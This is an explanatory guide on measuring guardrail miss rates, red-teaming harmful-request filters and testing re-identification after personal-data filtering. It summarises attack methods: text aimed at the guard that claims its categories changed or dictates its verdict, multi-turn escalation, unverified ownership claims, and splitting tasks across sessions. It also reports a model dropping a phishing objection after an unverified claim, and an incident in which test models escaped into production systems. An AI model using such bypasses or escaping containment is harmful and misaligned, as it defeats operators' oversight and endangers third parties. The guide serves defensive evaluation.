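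*PII-Bench* covers indirect identifiers more directly than the unified-label study does. Its categories include age, gender, occupation, education, employer and income, which it defines as details that can identify a person in combination. But its privacy score counts each detail separately, so keeping a rare occupation is penalized no more than keeping a gender. The details needed to answer a question can also identify someone. The research candidate's work history may fit only one person, and a filter that followed the benchmark's labels perfectly would leave it in the prompt.

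## Building a fixed test set and measuring the miss rate

An operator can rarely take its miss rate from published results, because its rules, users and languages differ from those in the published tests. It can instead build a fixed test set, a collection of labelled cases that stays the same for every filter tested. There is no settled standard for building one. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices for AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge. Still, recent benchmarks suggest a workable six-step procedure.

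### Step 1: write rules that two people would apply alike

"Protect client confidentiality" is too vague a policy for labeling test cases. The housing charity could instead write: "Mask a client's name, contact details, workplace, village, and any accident or crime that involved the client or a relative." Under that rule, the filter should catch both the bus route and the ferry accident in the caseworker's note.

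OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* tells operators to supply their own taxonomy, definitions and thresholds. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a set of third-party notes on the same guard model, recommends a policy in four parts: the task, short definitions, criteria for a violation, and borderline examples of both violations and allowed content. For example, a bank might allow a question about how identity thieves open accounts but forbid one about which of its own checks are easiest to pass. The people who label the test set can use the same policy.

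A vague rule usually shows up in the next step, as disagreement concentrated on the cases it covers.

### Step 2: have two people label every case

The two people work separately and don't see any filter's verdict. A trial round helps them interpret the rules the same way. For *ReasoningShield* (2025), a guard that checks models' written reasoning, three experts read a shared manual, labelled 50 samples and discussed their differences until their kappa rose from 0.71 to 0.80. Their kappa on the two full datasets was 0.72 and 0.75, so only part of the improvement apparently carried over.

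Kappa corrects the observed agreement for what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people agree on 92 of 100 cases. If each calls half the cases harmful, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.84. If each calls 90 of them harmful, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.56. A tester should report both the percentage agreement and kappa. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three people labelled answers to one set of jailbreaks and were unanimous on 92% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.527. On another set, kappa was similar at 0.475, but they were unanimous on only 64%, which is a much more serious problem for anyone using the labels.

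Disputed cases should stay in the record. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people agreed on 23,787 of 27,819 labels (85.5%), and the paper groups the rest by which two labels they chose. Many disputes between "warn" and "refuse" would suggest an unclear rule about severity, whereas disputes between "allow" and "refuse" are about whether the text breaks a rule. A third person can settle each case, but the tester should calculate recall with and without the disputed ones. Some disagreement is unavoidable in borderline cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 on prompts chosen because a strong guard had misclassified them.

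Using guard models as labellers would be cheaper, but the results would leave out any failures that both they and the filter under test miss. Guard models also disagree with each other. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found a kappa of 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the other pairs of automated judges, though trends averaged over many samples were broadly similar.

### Step 3: combine four sources of cases

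Real traffic reflects the wording and topics of the deployment. Nearly all of it is harmless, so it is mainly useful for measuring false alarms, though it may also include harmful prompts that staff or users have reported. When testing a personal-data filter, the tester can replace real people's details with invented ones of the same form.

Public test sets allow comparison with other people's results, but a filter may have been trained on them, so the test also needs new, unpublished prompts. If some of these imitate the style of the public ones, a large drop in recall on them suggests contamination rather than unfamiliar style. Young's study could not distinguish between these two explanations. The company that runs a hosted filter can see any prompt sent to it, so the tester should hold some back for a final comparison. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a government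 programme that also tests models on data they have not been exposed to.

The fourth source is harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) shows why a test needs both these look-alikes and ordinary harmless prompts. It used 100 of each, along with 100 harmful prompts. When the content arrived outside the normal text channel, two text-only guards blocked none of the 300 prompts. The harmless prompts showed that the guards were giving every input the same verdict. With only the harmful prompts, the zero could have been mistaken for poor detection. In the normal text channel, one guard's false positive rate was 65 percentage points higher on the look-alikes than on the ordinary harmless prompts.

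Merging sources can introduce new errors. In *Gate AI*, a vendor's evaluation of its own detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) search for near-copies across 16 public datasets, because the same prompt can appear in two of them with opposite labels. They also check whether scores rise with prompt length. If the harmful prompts are mostly longer than the harmless ones, a filter can do well by flagging long texts.

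### Step 4: pair plain requests with disguised ones

Suppose a filter catches 90% of plain requests and 60% of disguised ones. The disguise may have caused the drop, or the disguised requests may be about harder subjects. Including each request in the test set in both plain and disguised form rules out the second explanation.

In its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons scores a model's answers to 1,200 plain prompts, then rewrites prompts with an attack generator and scores the answers again. The same evaluators score both sets of answers, and the difference, which MLCommons calls the "Resilience Gap", is available for each hazard. MLCommons reports that none of the 39 models tested did as well under attack as on plain prompts. The same design works for a filter's verdicts. The counts below are invented.

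| | Disguised version caught | Disguised version missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version caught | 115 | 65 | 180 |
| Plain version missed | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Recall falls by 30 points. The disguise hid the 65 requests that the filter caught only in plain form. The filter missed 15 requests in both forms, so it probably needs better coverage of their subjects.

Testers should check that each rewrite still asks for the same thing as the original prompt. If it doesn't, the test counts a harmless prompt as a miss. Testers should also disguise some harmless requests in the same ways, because otherwise a filter that flags every unusual format looks perfect.

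### Step 5: match false positive rates, then compare recall

To compare two filters fairly, the tester runs both on harmless messages from the deployment (20,000 in this invented example) and sets the thresholds so that each filter flags the same share.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages flagged, supplied threshold | 1,000 (5%) | 40 (0.2%) |
| Recall, supplied threshold | 90% | 78% |
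| Harmless messages flagged, matched threshold | 200 (1%) | 200 (1%) |
| Recall, matched threshold | 71% | 86% |

Filter A leads by 12 points as supplied and trails by 15 once the rates match.

*BioFirewall* (2026) compares methods of screening genetic designs for biological hazards, and the ranking of two of them reverses when their false positive rates are matched. The sequence filter caught 72% of hazardous records at a 1% false positive rate. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 83% under one way of reading its answers, but it flagged 37.6% of the harmless records. At that same false positive rate, the sequence filter caught 99.8% of hazardous records. The paper cautions against reading much into this reversal, because almost any competent filter catches nearly everything when it may flag a third of harmless cases.

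Comparing filters at low false positive rates is more useful but requires many more harmless cases. *BioFirewall*'s test had 362, so about four determined the 1% threshold. The sequence filter's recall was 23% with the threshold above every harmless record, 72% at a 1% false positive rate, and 92% at 1.5%. A few harmless records could therefore change which filter has the higher recall. With 20,000 harmless messages, 200 determine the 1% threshold and 20 determine the 0.1% threshold.

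The right false-positive rate depends on the deployment. Goehausen and Sousa use 1% because, they report, users start to ignore or bypass a detector above roughly that level. They also point out that choosing a threshold on the cases used for the final score makes the result look slightly too good, so the tester should set the threshold on one part of the data and measure on another. If one filter gives only yes or no, the tester can adjust the other filter's threshold to match its false-positive rate.

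Traffic assumed to be harmless may contain some harmful prompts, as *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges for its benign datasets. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that correctly flags those messages appears to have a false positive rate 0.1 percentage points higher than its true rate. With a target of 0.1%, these messages alone would reach the limit, so someone should read the flagged messages to check whether they are harmful.

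The tester should also calculate error rates by counting the filter's actual decisions. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examined a published test whose software estimated error rates by drawing lines between measured points. The published false positive rate for one classifier was 50%, but direct counting gave 23 of 1,500, or 1.5%.

Probes need this step again whenever the protected model changes, because its activations change too. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) measures recall and false positives at the old threshold before and after an update.

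### Step 6: break down the misses and count the failures

The tester reports recall separately for each harm category, language and length range, with the number of cases beside each figure. For a personal-data filter, the categories should separate direct from indirect identifiers, since the results on *REDACT* differed so much by type. The tester should break down the false positive rate in the same way, because a single threshold can produce few false alarms in English and many in Hindi.

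Errors, timeouts and unreadable outputs need a separate column. Suppose a filter flags 150 of 200 harmful prompts, allows 30 and returns no usable verdict on 20. As with Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, recall depends on what the system does with those 20. Recall is 75% if the system lets them through and 85% if it blocks them. Leaving them out gives 83%, which is wrong in both cases. The omission is easy to spot because the reported outcomes add up to 180 when the tester sent 200 prompts.

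### Margins of error and the zero-miss bound

For a recall of p measured on n independent cases, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 145 prompts and a recall of 50%, the margin of error is 8.1 points either way. The margin is smaller when recall is close to 0% or 100%, and is about 5 points at 90% recall. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts, or 580. For a category with ten prompts and 50% recall, the margin is 31 points.

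The formula becomes unreliable on small sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with a known true score. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained that score only 92.5% of the time. When the measured rate is 0% or 100%, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can calculate, or a simple Bayesian interval. For a filter that catches 19 of 20 prompts, the usual formula gives a range of 85% to an impossible 105%, while Wilson gives 76% to 99%. The bootstrap, which resamples the data, does not fix this. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), 95% bootstrap intervals for yes-or-no results on small samples contained the true value about 83% of the time, compared with 95% for Wilson intervals.

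A paired test has its own formula, because the same requests appear on both sides. If b requests are caught only in plain form and c only in disguise, the margin on the drop is:

margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

In the paired example above, b is 65, c is 5 and n is 200, so the drop is 30 points with a margin of about 7 points. The same calculation can compare two filters run on the same prompts.

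A guardrail can have no misses on a test set and still have a miss rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% confidence bound, which is close to 3/n. With no misses in 300 trials, the bound is 1.0%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. For a category with ten prompts, the exact bound is 26%, so a guardrail that catches all ten could still miss a quarter of such requests.

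The bound holds only for prompts drawn from the same source as the test. Catching 300 prompts from a public jailbreak collection doesn't precisely bound the miss rate for newly invented disguises. The trials must also be independent. If the 300 prompts are 30 requests in ten disguises each, and the versions of each request tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 30 trials and the bound is closer to 10%. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the standard correction for such clusters gave intervals that were too narrow on small test sets, for which they recommend Bayesian methods. NIST has tested statistical models that also estimate the difficulty of each item.

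### GuardSet-X: a test built from written policies

*GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a large test built this way. It is based on more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, including finance, law, education and social media. Language models split the documents into more than 1,000 rules, each about a single action, and grouped the rules into over 400 risk categories.

For each rule, a model with weak safeguards wrote cases that break it. The researchers then used another prompt to change each case as little as possible so that it complied. A filter that reacts only to the topic will flag both versions or neither. The researchers also turned cases into questions, instructions and conversations, for a total of over 100,000. Each label comes from the instruction that produced the case, so an operator who copies the method should have people check that the "safe" version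 complies.

The adversarial variants add to an unsafe case some text that targets the guard rather than the protected model. The researchers started from three ideas: claiming that the guard's categories have changed, giving it an unrelated reasoning task, and trying to dictate its verdict. A program then repeatedly revised the added text based on the guard's output. The researchers tested five guards on cases that all five had caught without the added text, so any miss comes from that text.

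| Guard | Missed after the addition, average | Lowest field | Highest field |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.8% | 3.6% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 64.5% | 33.2% | 99.1% |
| Aegis Defensive (NVIDIA) | 67.7% | 42.0% | 89.2% |
| MDJudge 2 (OpenSafetyLab) | 77.6% | 52.9% | 97.0% |
| Granite Guardian 5B (IBM) | 92.8% | 67.4% | 99.7% |

This is strong evidence that high recall on plain cases does not carry over to attacks on the guard itself, but weaker evidence for the ranking of the guards. The researchers made the variants only from unsafe cases, so a guard that flags any text with such an addition would look robust. They also ran the guards at their default settings instead of matching their false positive rates. WildGuard's scores on plain social media messages imply that it flagged roughly 39% of the safe ones, compared with 23% for Granite Guardian 5B, so some of its lead may come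 from flagging more readily.

Kang and colleagues also conclude that guards err on the side of misses rather than false alarms. Across all 19 guards, average precision on social media was 0.701 and average recall was 0.479. Because the set is about half safe and half unsafe, these averages imply that a typical guard missed 52% of unsafe cases and flagged around 20% of safe ones. Misses were more common, but a 20% false positive rate is too high to call the guards cautious about flagging, even though the safe cases were designed to be difficult.

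Some of the misses come from gaps in coverage. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none of the finance cases, which cover topics such as insider trading and money laundering, while IBM's 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian caught 86%. Lowering a threshold may catch few extra cases in a category the filter does not recognise. Results also varied between rules on the same platform. On the Instagram cases, the average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. About 59% of the cases come from social media, so a single pooled score would mostly reflect performance on those cases.

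### When someone reacts to the filter

A fixed test set measures how often a filter misses attempts written in advance, but not what happens when a blocked user rewrites the request and tries again. If a filter misses 5% of disguised versions and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). The real chance could be lower because attempts at the same request are rarely independent, or higher if the user learns from each refusal.

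The program that generated GuardSet-X's variants used a guard's decisions as feedback, but the stored variants do not change. A developer can train a filter to catch all of them without making it harder to find new ones.

Tests of models suggest that single-message and multi-turn results can differ widely. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compares the two kinds of attack on 15 models in its report *proprietary problems*. With multi-turn attacks, the success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.4% against Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by 34.7 points against Amazon's Nova Lite. The rate changed by more than 15 points for eight of the models, rising for some and falling for others, so a tester cannot estimate the multi-turn result by adding a standard correction to the single-message one.

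## Red-teaming the harmful-request filter

In a red-team exercise, people or programs search for inputs that make a safeguard fail. The testers usually adapt, using the system's response to one attempt to write the next. An adaptive search measures how much work it takes to get a forbidden answer, whereas a fixed test set gives a miss rate.

Adaptive testers have defeated many defences that did well on fixed test sets. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

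### Fifty attempts at one request

If a filter misses 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 64% in 20 attempts and 92% in 50. But real attempts at the same request share a subject and a goal, and often much of their wording, so a filter that catches one will probably catch similar ones. The three hypothetical filters below each miss 5% of disguised prompts on average.

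| How the 5% average arises | Chance of a miss in 50 attempts at one randomly chosen request |
|---|---|
| Every attempt at every request has a 5% chance | 92% |
| One request in ten gets through half the time, the others never | 10% |
| One request in 20 always gets through, the others never | 5% |

A fixed set with one disguised version of each request would give all three filters the same score. Fifty attempts at a single request would show how the filters differ, but a tester who tried 50 different requests once each would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one miss, whichever filter was being tested. An exercise therefore needs some sessions that stay on one request and some that move quickly between requests.

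Learning raises the chance of success because a tester who notices that one framing gets further than another will build on it. The fortieth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. The operator can't tell from the fixed-set miss rate which effect is stronger for a particular filter, and has to run the search to find out.

### Permission and scope

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which preceded the work by Cunningham and colleagues on Anthropic's later filters, describes a red-teaming exercise that other operators can use as a model. Anthropic put an input classifier and an output classifier around Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, chosen for their available time, experience and ethical judgement. About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least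 15 prompts and were blocked at least three times.

Before testing starts, the operator should write down who may test, from which accounts, on which system and between which dates. The document should also list what is off limits, such as real customers' accounts and the servers themselves. If another company hosts the model, the operator also needs that company's permission. Testing on a copy protects live users, but the copy must run the same filter versions and thresholds as the live system.

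Programs that search for harmful requests the filter misses need technical limits as well as written ones. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During an authorised evaluation, AI models with deliberately relaxed safeguards escaped the test environment and broke into production systems.

### Questions with harmless answers

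Testers need a short list of target questions that the policy forbids. Sharma and colleagues chose ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics, with answers that would not be hazardous in themselves.

An operator can sometimes test the filter with invented facts. For example, a bank that forbids its assistant to explain which identity checks are easiest to pass could give the test copy a description of checks that don't exist and ask testers to find out which is the weakest. A successful jailbreak would then reveal nothing a fraudster could use.

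The stand-in questions must still fall under the filter's policy, which the operator can check by first asking each one without a disguise. If the filter allows the plain version, it doesn't detect the subject, so testing a disguised version would reveal nothing about the disguise. Stand-ins also can't show whether the filter detects the dangerous subjects they replace, which is one reason to keep the fixed test set.

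The choice of questions strongly affects the result. In Anthropic's bounty, four reports got a substantive answer to the most resistant question, while more than 30 got one to the easiest. The same filters would have looked much stronger if all the questions had been as resistant as the hardest one. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

### What the testers may see

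At a minimum, testers see what an ordinary user sees, either a reply or a refusal. The operator can also tell them which layer blocked an attempt, what score the filter gave it, or how the whole system works. Testers with more information usually find misses sooner. This makes the exercise stricter, but the time they take then underestimates how long an outsider would need.

Anthropic told its testers how the system was built. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their submitted answers met the standard for success and let them resubmit once. A real attacker without expertise would lack that feedback, because they couldn't tell whether a technical answer was right.

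The operator should log each layer's verdict separately, whatever testers see, because a refusal by the protected model can otherwise look like a success by the input guardrail. Sharma and colleagues ran a random 10% of the prompts from the bounty against several set-ups.

| Set-up | Prompts that produced a successful answer |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model trained to refuse harmful requests | about 14% |
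| Same model with the input classifier | 2% |
| Same model with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The unprotected model gave a successful answer to only 16% of the prompts, probably because, according to the paper, testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters. A disguise can make a request so vague that the answer is of little use. The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the prompts that would otherwise have succeeded, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest.

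### Single prompts, conversations and a budget

The plan should include both single prompts and conversations, since Cisco's study showed that results from one don't predict results from the other well. Across its 15 closed models, attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time with single prompts, and between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time in conversations. The models' ranking also changed. Attacks on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite succeeded 34.1% of the time with single prompts but 7.9% of the time in conversations, the lowest rate of the 15.

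Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%, so the test copy should run with the same settings as the live system.

The study tested each model with 2,006 single prompts but only about 97 conversations, so the requests in the two sets can't match one to one, and some of the difference may come from the requests themselves. It tested only the models' built-in safeguards, without separate content filters, so its percentages are not miss rates for a guardrail. Cisco argues from the results that organisations need guardrails outside the model. It sells such guardrails, and the study provides no evidence of how well they would have worked.

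The budget should set the number of hours, turns per conversation and retries. Short test conversations can fail to reveal the filter's misses. *MUSE* (2026) tested five automated attack strategies against six models, with a limit of ten turns. One strategy tended to succeed early, yet only 39% of its successes came in the first three turns. Another, which escalates gradually, kept adding successes up to the tenth turn. These tests also covered models rather than filters, but a guardrail that reads the whole conversation faces the same kind of attack.

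The operator should also decide in advance whether testing stops at the first success. Stopping then saves money, but the operator learns of only one miss and can't tell how many others there are. The bank might reasonably start with three testers working 20 hours each, and ask them to continue after a success and look for a different kind of miss.

### Grading the answers

A prompt that gets past every layer may still produce an answer that is wrong, vague or about something else. Sharma and colleagues graded answers in four stages:

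1. They put each question to a version of the model without safety training, to see what an unrestricted answer contains.
2. A language model turned those answers into a rubric, a list of the key points that such an answer usually includes.
3. A second language model counted how many of those points appeared in the tester's answer.
4. They compared the count with the average for unrestricted answers. An answer that reached half the average counted as a success for the bounty.

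Testers found ways to exploit this method. Some replaced the dangerous terms in a question with vaguer ones and got general technical information that happened to match points on the rubric. Others asked for very long answers, which scored points because of their length. When the researchers read high-scoring answers, they found that many lacked the context a person would need to act on them. The researchers concluded that testers had mostly exploited the grading rather than bypassed the filters.

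This is a plausible reading, though it comes from the company whose filters were being tested. The rubric could also make the opposite error and fail a short answer that contained the one point that mattered. At least one person who knows the subject should therefore read every apparent success and a sample of the failures, preferably without knowing how the program graded them.

*MT-JailBench* (2026), a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, reports that measured success changes substantially with the choice of grader, because graders differ on where partial progress becomes success. An operator comparing this year's exercise with last year's should keep the same grader or regrade the old answers with the new one.

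### Storing and retesting the findings

A successful exercise produces working attacks and possibly harmful answers. The operator should keep these in an encrypted store that only named people can open, and set a date for deleting them. A report for wider circulation can describe which property of the prompt got past the filter and cite the prompt only by reference number.

Testers must also keep records that can be verified. Anthropic required testers to submit the message ID of each exchange. If a report passed on at least two questions, the company retrieved the original prompt and answer and graded them again.

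One report in the bounty initially appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had in fact flagged the harmful text correctly, but a software error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Testing the classifier alone would not have found the error, so the operator should run the retest on the complete system.

After a fix, the retest should include the original attack, the harmless prompts from the fixed set, and new attempts by a tester who knows what changed. Repeating only the original attack shows little, because a filter can learn to block one prompt and still miss close variants. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's blog post, describes the OpenAI system card's account of pre-launch tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute reportedly found universal jailbreaks for cyber-attack requests in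 every round of testing, and OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks.

### What Anthropic's testers found

According to Anthropic's summary, the bounty ran for two months and produced 113 reports. The researchers analysed 85 after removing those that were invalid, off-topic or superseded. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers, but none did so for all ten. When the answers had to be about as detailed as the unrestricted model's, no report answered more than five questions, and the best tester answered six across all their reports.

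The researchers estimated the hours spent red-teaming from usage logs. They divided time into intervals of equal length and counted a tester as active in any interval in which the tester sent a prompt. They chose the interval length that best matched the hours 69 testers reported in a survey. The result was 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active tester. People may overstate their hours in a survey, so the true figure could be lower.

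Anthropic paid testers $95,000 in total, about $20 per estimated hour of work, and up to $15,000 for a single report. Testers qualified for payment once an answer had half the detail of an unrestricted one, so they had little reason to push further. A criminal who expected to earn much more might have persisted longer.

The largest reservation is that the prototype raised too many false alarms, refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot. Few services could operate with such a filter, and its resistance to attack is weak evidence of how well it would work at a usable threshold. Sharma and colleagues later built an improved version that wrongly refused about 1.74% of that traffic and let through fewer of the bounty's sampled attacks. But the testers had written those attacks against the older system, so the new one faced only a fixed set of attacks that weren't designed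 to beat it. Anthropic has since run a separate red-teaming exercise on its two-stage system, which flags far less traffic.

Another result from 2025 shows why no exercise can rule out a universal jailbreak. In February, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude for a week, with one question at each of eight levels. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions. One team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, and another did so with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The questions and rules differed from those of the earlier bounty, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

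### What a count of universal jailbreaks leaves out

Anthropic counts universal jailbreaks because it most wants to prevent non-experts from getting help with long, dangerous technical processes. They need detailed, reliable answers at nearly every step and can't spot the wrong ones. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the effect of partial protection by assuming a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their best tester's six out of ten. If a process had ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten would be 0.6% (0.6¹⁰).

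The model is meant as an illustration, and its assumptions favor the defender in one respect, because the steps in a real process are related and a method that works on one may well work on the next. An attacker can also look elsewhere for a missing step.

For many operators, the count would leave out most of what matters. If a bank's assistant reveals one weak check, the harm is done even if the same trick fails on nine other questions. By that standard, Anthropic's bounty found dozens of failures, including more than 30 reports with a substantive answer to the easiest question. The count also excludes harmful answers to questions that weren't on the list and harmless requests that the filter refused.

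The operator should define a successful jailbreak based on its own policy. If a single answer can do harm, the operator should count every question answered and every distinct way of getting the answer. If harm requires many answers, counting universal jailbreaks is more informative.

### Measuring effort

Effort can be measured in several ways, and they can rank the same filters differently. The figures below are invented.

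| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to first success | 1 | 8 |
| Successes per 1,000 attempts | 2 | 30 |
| Questions answered, out of ten | 1 | 9 |

Testers took longer to break Filter B than Filter A, but the weakness they eventually found worked on almost every request. The bank, for which a single answer is a breach, might prefer Filter B because it takes longer to break. An operator worried about long technical processes would prefer Filter A.

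Hours to first success is easy to understand, but it depends on a single event and on who was testing. If nobody succeeds, the operator should report the hours spent as a lower limit. Successes per thousand attempts uses more of the data, but a tester can inflate it by repeating a method that works, and a program can deflate it by sending thousands of poor prompts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how testers at the UK AI Security Institute used a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a system that had refused a request. Attempts matter more than hours for an operator that suspends accounts after repeated flags, because an attacker sending that many prompts would need many accounts.

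The share of harmful questions answered is the measure closest to actual harm, but it depends on which questions are on the list. If no attempt gets through in n tries, the usual 95% upper limit of 3/n on the success rate doesn't apply, because it assumes independent attempts and one person's attempts build on each other.

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to break and the second more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The expert used a publicly known weakness to break the first model, but the institute had to develop a new attack for the second. The ratio reflects a real improvement, but part of it comes from the difference between looking up an attack and inventing one. The comparison also covers only two models,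 so it doesn't show a trend across the industry.

Protection also varied with the subject of the request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. A bank shouldn't expect anything close to five hours for questions about fraud. More capable models aren't necessarily harder to break, either. In data from a public contest, the institute found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about 10% of the variation).

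More recent figures are similar in size but hard to compare. The Star reported in May 2026 that the institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures effort in money instead. It estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The highest estimate was more than 100 times the lowest. The paper found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

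FAR.AI's figure can be consistent with Penligent's account, in which the institute broke GPT-5.6 within hours in some rounds, because the institute was testing before launch and OpenAI says it then acted on the attacks it received. The figure is also a lower limit that depends on the attacks FAR.AI ran, and a skilled person with a new idea could succeed for less. Money is still a useful measure because it can combine the cost of people's time with the cost of running automated attacks.

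### What to test first

When the testing budget is small, evidence from real attackers suggests starting with simple disguises. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, collected prompt logs that attackers had left on machines running AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. It found no sophisticated encoding. Most often the attacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied.

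Claiming to own the target equipment was among the most common disguises. Other users said the work was for a security competition or a bug bounty. Some split a risky task across sessions and files, and one group used neutral verbs so that each request looked innocuous. In one case, a model objected that a bulk email campaign was close to phishing. The user then claimed that the addresses belonged to his past customers, and the model accepted this without evidence and withdrew its objections.

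The sample probably underrepresents careful attackers because, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had exposed the material by accident. Talos gives no rates, and a log shows that a request succeeded but not whether a separate filter inspected it. The evidence comes from hacking and spam, and the users mostly wanted working code. Still, it shows that some attackers succeed without elaborate methods, which is enough reason to test simple methods before paying for experts.

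Published tests of guard models point the same way. Young's newly written prompts, many of which presented a request as business or research, got past most guards, and Karne found that indirect wording alone could hide harmful intent. A sensible order for an operator would be:

1. Plain requests, to find subjects that the filter doesn't cover at all.
2. The same requests with an unverified claim of permission, ownership or professional purpose.
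3. The same requests in neutral or indirect wording.
4. Requests spread over several turns, and then over several sessions from one account.
5. Languages and encodings that the protected model can read but the filter may not.
6. An open-ended search by experts or programs.

The first three steps take little effort, and if the filter fails them, the operator already has something to fix. The first is easy to neglect, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak, even within a well-defended category.

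The written policy needs a rule for claims of permission before anyone tests them. An input guardrail reads only text and can't check whether a user owns a server or works for a bank's fraud team. The operator has to decide which requests the filter may allow because of such a claim, and whether proof should come from outside the conversation, such as from a staff login. Testers can send each request with and without the claim. If the policy gives unverified claims no weight, the filter has missed any request that it blocks without the claim but allows with it.

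Before testing requests spread over several sessions, testers should find out what the filter receives. If it receives each session separately, a few attempts will confirm that it misses these requests, and further testing would be wasted until the operator changes what the filter receives.

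## Testing whether people can still be identified after filtering

A personal-data filter can mask 99% of the names and phone numbers in a set of prompts and still leave many of the people identifiable. Span recall doesn't measure this, so the operator has to ask somebody to try to identify people from the filtered prompts.

Data protection law also depends on whether a person can be identified. The UK Information Commissioner's Office guidance *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* explains that a person can be identifiable to a reader who doesn't know their name, as long as the reader can distinguish that person from others with a degree of certainty.

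### A test with 200 invented clients

Suppose the housing charity tests its filter by having one staff member invent 200 clients, each with a name, phone number, email address, occupation, village, family detail and one unusual event. A second person works these details into prompts like those caseworkers write, such as a note to summarise or a letter to redraft, and labels every mention. The charity runs the prompts through the filter at its live settings. A tester who has seen none of this material then reads each filtered prompt beside a list of all 200 clients, and either names the client they think it describes or declines to guess.

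In this invented example, the prompts contain 1,200 mentions of direct identifiers and 800 of indirect ones. The filter masks 1,188 of the direct mentions (99%) and 480 of the indirect ones (60%), so overall span recall is 83%. Of the 200 prompts, the tester names the right client for 88 (44%, with a margin of error of about seven points), names the wrong client for 22 and declines to guess for 90. Random guessing on every prompt would get one right on average (0.5%).

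The 12 direct identifiers the filter missed were in nine prompts, and the tester matched all nine. The other 79 matches relied on indirect identifiers alone. Even if the filter had caught every name, phone number and email address, at least 79 clients would therefore still have been identifiable.

To find out which of the remaining details let the tester identify people, the charity masks one more type of detail by hand and gives the prompts to a new tester, because the first would remember them.

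| Type also masked | Prompts in which it had survived | Clients correctly matched |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88 |
| Family detail | 100 | 76 |
| Village | 40 | 60 |
| Occupation | 70 | 55 |
| Unusual event | 110 | 42 |

Masking the 40 villages prevents 28 matches, while masking the 100 family details prevents only 12, even though a count of missed spans would make family details look like the bigger problem. The reductions add up to more than 79 because many matches depend on two details, and masking either one prevents the match. Testers vary in skill, so the charity should use several for each version and ignore small differences.

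A control run with every labelled detail masked is worth the extra time. If testers still match many more than one client, the prompts contain clues that nobody labelled.

### Lists that make the test too easy

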